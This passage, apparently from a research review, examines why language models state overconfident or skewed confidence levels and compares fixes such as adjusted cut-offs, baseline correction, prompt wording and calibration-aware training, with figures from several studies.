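Raters' preferences could affect stated confidence more directly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared two chat models before and after preference training. On multiple-choice questions, the models used much of a 0–10 confidence scale before the training but mostly stayed near the top afterward.

Leng and colleagues then tested reward models, which stand in for human raters during this training. They gave each reward model the same response twice, once with a random confidence between 7 and 10 and once with a random confidence between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even for responses that raters had rejected.

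*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a related pattern in ordinary phrases that express confidence or doubt. A reward model gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to statements with added expressions of certainty, and −1.86 to hedged statements. Human raters didn't favour expressions of certainty either, but they were biased against hedges. So this training may teach models to avoid sounding unsure more than it teaches them to sound sure.

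It is less clear how this changes the stated number. In Leng and colleagues' standard version of preference training, no prompt asked for a confidence level, so the reward model had no number to reward, yet calibration still got worse. Damani and colleagues' model ended up stating confidence near 100% without any preference training. Preference training probably contributes to the lean toward high confidence, but it can't be the only cause.

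### Favoured labels and borrowed phrases

Models can also favour a label for reasons unrelated to the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues showed this for GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), mainly on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the prompt's examples or came near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. The same tendencies could make a model say "I don't know" because the last example has that answer, or "Yes" because it is a common word.

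These tests are old and used a model without chat training. A preference for frequent or recent labels can't explain why replies favor one answer when the prompt has no examples. A fixed preference for one word can't explain why Llama2-Chat 13B, given the same prompt, mostly answered "Yes" on TriviaQA and "No" on PopQA.

A model might also learn phrases such as "90% confident" from the style of its training text, without learning when they are justified. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tested this on OLMo models, whose training text is public. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence level and the model's reply. To estimate each document's influence, they compared how training on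 it would change the model's parameters with how training on the test conversation would change them. The more similar the changes, the higher the estimated influence.

They then compared every document about the question with every document about confidence. The documents about the question won only about 44% of the comparisons in OLMo2-13B, but about 54% and 59% in two 7-billion-parameter models.

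The evidence is weak, though, because the search matched words rather than meaning, and leaving the stated confidence out of the calculation hardly changed the results. Xia and colleagues take the small change as a sign that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the results do little to explain why a model stated 90% rather than 60%.

### Components that raise stated confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for the cause inside the model. It tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, MMLU and a version of Natural Questions. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The method has four main steps:

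1. Take a question that the model got wrong, and make a copy of the conversation with the right answer in place of the model's.
2. Just before the model gives its rating, measure how strongly it favours six high ratings over six low ones, using the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities.
3. Keep the cases in which inserting the right answer sharply lowers this preference.
4. Estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the difference, then test the most important ones by removing or replacing them.

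The measure in step 2 is a reasonable substitute for the rating because changes in the measure correlated with changes in stated confidence, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

Removing the 3,000 most important connections in each network, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings on PopQA and Natural Questions. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components for PopQA were also among the top ten for the other two question sets.

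The researchers then weakened the signal from the top ten components while the models rated all their answers, right and wrong. The table shows the ECE before and after, at the strength that worked best.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.570 → 0.020 |
| Natural Questions | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.507 → 0.088 |
| MMLU | 0.281 → 0.188 | 0.171 → 0.074 |

These components don't seem to detect whether an answer is wrong. In a check on Qwen, inserting the right answer lowered the preference for high ratings by 8.5 points on the raw scale, compared with 7.7 for a different wrong answer of the same type and 8.7 for an unrelated phrase. The components appear to raise confidence in whatever the model answered. The search covered only wrong answers, so they may also raise confidence in right ones, where high confidence is appropriate.

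A much lower ECE also doesn't show that the ratings became more informative. At the setting with the lowest ECE in the table, Llama had a Brier score of 0.161 on PopQA. A model that got a fifth of the questions right and always stated 20% would score 0.16. If Llama's accuracy was near that level, the intervention had mostly replaced a constant high rating with a suitably low one. A weaker setting gave a Brier score of 0.146, so its ratings probably kept some useful variation. The paper doesn't report AUROC, which would directly measure how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

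*Wired for Overconfidence* compares its intervention with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to the chance of being right. Platt scaling had a lower ECE in all four comparisons (for example, 0.036 compared with 0.088 for Llama on Natural Questions). It is also easier to apply because it needs graded answers but no access to the model's internals, while the intervention needs both.

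### Why the lean can go either way

Most of these causes push towards "sure", but others push towards doubt. A simple way to combine them is to split a yes-or-no reply into two parts:

log [P(yes) / P(no)] = evidence + lean

Suppose the evidence is +1 for a typical known question and −1 for a typical unknown one. With a lean of +3, the totals are +4 and +2, so P(yes) is 0.98 and 0.88, and both replies are "Yes". With a lean of −3, P(yes) is 0.12 and 0.02, and both replies are "No". Changing the lean alone reverses the replies.

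Chat training can affect how strongly a model leans toward saying it is certain. In *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer questions from Natural Questions and say whether they were certain. Vicuna 7B said it was uncertain 2.8% of the time, and LLaMA2-Chat 7B 16.8% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the figures were 5.7% and 44.8%. Both chat models started from the same pretrained Llama 2 model and had similar accuracy, so the difference probably comes mostly from their later training.

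A reward for stated confidence can introduce a lean too, even if honesty earns the most. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* analyses a reward whose expected value, apart from a constant factor, is:

(pk + 1) ln(ck + 1) − ck

Here p is the chance of being right, c is the stated confidence, and k is a positive number that the developer chooses. The value is highest when c = p, but it falls more when c is too low than when c is too high by the same amount. With k = 10 and p = 0.5, it is 5.75 for stating 50%, 5.48 for 70% and 5.32 for 30%. A model that can't estimate p exactly therefore does better to err on the high side. The mirror image of this reward would favour erring on the low side.

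### When moving the cut-off helps

If a bias toward yes or no shifts all the scores but still leaves questions the model can answer above those it can't, a different cut-off can correct the replies. In an invented example, a model can answer 50 of 100 questions, but its P(yes) is above 0.8 for all of them.

| P(yes) | Known questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 15 | 10 |
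| 0.90 | 7 | 15 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 20 |

With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the model answers "Yes" to all 100 questions, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. With a cut-off of 0.92, it answers "Yes" to 40 of the 50 known questions and 15 of the 50 unknown ones, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. The AUROC is 0.80 in both cases.

Now suppose a second model gives each score to equal numbers of known and unknown questions. Any cut-off accepts the same share of both groups, so balanced accuracy stays at 50%. In a chat window, the two models look identical because each replies "Yes" 100 times. Telling them apart requires token probabilities and graded answers.

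Choosing the cut-off also requires graded questions. With 50 known questions, an acceptance rate measured at 80% could easily be 11 points too high or too low. Someone who knows only that the model gets about half the questions right could instead accept the highest-scoring half. In the example, this gives nearly the same cut-off, since 55 questions score 0.95 or higher. But the lean can change with the subject, so a cut-off that suits one set of questions may not suit another.

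Some models state confidence that barely separates their right answers from their wrong ones. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, for an answer and a percentage confidence on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. It gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and the AUROC was 0.554, so no cut-off on those percentages could help much. The model contained useful information about its errors that was almost entirely missing from its stated confidence. Its uncertainty over the first token had an AUROC of 0.701, and the best probe reached 0.837.

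### Subtracting a content-free baseline

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues also proposed a correction that needs no graded answers. They replaced the text to classify with a placeholder that has no content, such as "N/A", and measured the probability the model gave each label. Since "N/A" is neither positive nor negative, any preference must come from the prompt or the model. To remove that preference, they divided each label's probability on real text by its probability on "N/A" and rescaled the results. The correction improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points in their tests.

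For a yes-or-no self-assessment, with P₀ as the probability of "Yes" for the empty question, the correction is:

corrected odds = [P / (1 − P)] ÷ [P₀ / (1 − P₀)]

Dividing the odds is the same as subtracting the baseline's lean in the logarithmic formula above. If P₀ is 0.93 in the invented example, the four scores become 0.79, 0.59, 0.40 and 0.30. The usual cut-off of 0.5 then separates the questions the same way 0.92 did before. The correction requires only access to token probabilities and one extra call for each wording of the prompt.

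The correction works this well only because of the baseline chosen for the example. If P₀ were 0.80, all four corrected scores would still be above 0.5. Also, "N/A" is a neutral input for judging sentiment, but "Do you know the answer to N/A?" arguably deserves a "No". A model that sensibly answered "No" would have a low baseline, so the correction would push its other replies towards "Yes". An average over many real questions is probably a safer baseline, but choosing what that average should be requires a rough idea of the model's accuracy.

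### Changing the wording

Someone with only a chat window can still change the prompt. Ni and colleagues tried several changes. For "Punish", they added the warning "You will be punished if the answer is not right but you say certain". For "Explain", they asked the model to give the reason for its answer, and for "Challenge", they disputed the answer after the model gave it.

The table gives Natural Questions results for two old models, LLaMA2-Chat 7B and a 2023 version of ChatGPT. We calculated the last three columns from the published figures.

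| Model and prompt | Answers right | "Certain" when right | "Certain" when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, original | 29.9% | 95% | 78% | 0.83 |
| LLaMA2, Punish | 22.8% | 55% | 23% | 0.86 |
| LLaMA2, Explain | 33.3% | 95% | 83% | 0.72 |
| LLaMA2, Punish and Explain | 26.4% | 76% | 40% | 0.97 |
| LLaMA2, Challenge | 29.9% | 3% | 2% | 0.08 |
| ChatGPT, original | 38.5% | 86% | 62% | 0.76 |
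| ChatGPT, Punish | 37.3% | 76% | 49% | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT, Explain | 44.2% | 89% | 67% | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT, Punish and Explain | 43.3% | 87% | 59% | 0.90 |
| ChatGPT, Challenge | 38.5% | 4% | 16% | −0.82 |

The threat of punishment made both models say "certain" less often but hardly changed d′. It works much like moving the cut-off, but doesn't require token probabilities. Ni and colleagues report that LLaMA2's stated certainty matched whether its answer was right 71% of the time, up from 43%. But the model got only 22.8% of the answers right under that prompt, so it would have scored 77% by always saying "uncertain".

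"Explain" mainly improved the answers. In a sample of 500 questions, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.2% to 66.6%. Combining it with "Punish" gave the highest d′ for both models in the table. On HotpotQA, however, the combination was no better than "Punish" alone for LLaMA2 and made almost no difference for ChatGPT.

Challenging the models' answers made their self-assessments less reliable. LLaMA2 expressed uncertainty about 97% of its answers and lost nearly all its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. ChatGPT expressed certainty about wrong answers more often than about right ones, perhaps because it had switched to a new answer but was graded on its first one.

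Newer models respond to stated penalties, but not enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. The prompt stated how much credit the model would get for abstaining, which is equivalent to stating a penalty for mistakes. The models abstained more as this credit rose. But with the equivalent of a 3-point penalty, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. A score below zero means that each model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered.

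Adding a consistency check helped all four models at every penalty. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With no penalty, it chose the better answer instead. The check needs no graded answers or access to the model's internals, but it takes three calls per question instead of one.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Training can do more than move a cut-off, because it can teach a model to use information that its replies didn't previously reflect. Damani and colleagues added a penalty for poor confidence to the usual reward for a right answer:

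reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some scoring rules that reward honest confidence lack this property. Suppose the reward used the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome instead of the squared error. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would earn more by giving the wrong answer.

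Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. The table also includes a separate classifier that estimates confidence for the model trained on right answers only.

| Training | HotpotQA: right / AUROC / ECE | Six other sets: right / AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.54 / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% / 0.50 / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.50 / 0.46 |
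| The same, with a classifier | 63.0% / 0.66 / 0.07 | 53.9% / 0.58 / 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and confidence | 62.1% / 0.69 / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.68 / 0.21 |

The confidence reward improved both discrimination and calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, and much of the improvement carried over to new questions. The model's stated confidence still didn't reflect all the available information, since the answer's token probability had a higher AUROC on HotpotQA, at 0.72. The researchers had also removed some of the supporting paragraphs supplied with the HotpotQA questions, so the model may have partly learned to notice missing evidence. The method requires control of the model's weights and thousands of questions with known answers.

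Leng and colleagues correct the reward model, which removes the need for known answers. They train it to reward high confidence on responses that raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. For Llama3-8B, this lowered the ECE on GSM8K by 6.4 percentage points compared with standard preference training and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The method still requires preference data, and any mistakes in the raters' judgements carry over into the reward model.

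Training a model to abstain may not need correctness labels either. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used the model's token probabilities to choose which questions to train it to decline. In six models, this reduced wrong answers about as much as training on graded answers did, when both versions answered the same share of questions. But on 36% of all questions, the model still gave a wrong answer with a probability too high for the method to flag.

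Cacioli's study of Gemma 3 4B shows that the choice of training examples can undo the benefit. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. His preregistered plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false facts. This filter removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets.

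The plan failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Almost all the targets the model was trained on were high, so it learned to state high confidence whatever the question. Under the rules Cacioli had set in advance, this result meant the project should stop.

He then trained on all 2,000 questions as an unplanned follow-up. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new TriviaQA questions, while a control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at chance. The trained model stated almost only two confidence values, 95% and 5%. It was right 77% of the time at 95% and 22% of the time at 5%, so its replies separated right answers from wrong ones well but were still too extreme. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training, and the result comes from a single training run.

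Cacioli's method needs graded data too, because counting how many of the model's ten answers are correct requires an answer key. He nonetheless describes the targets as coming from the model's own samples and not from an outside judge of correctness. The method also requires ten answers for each training question, but after training the model can answer and state its confidence in a single reply.
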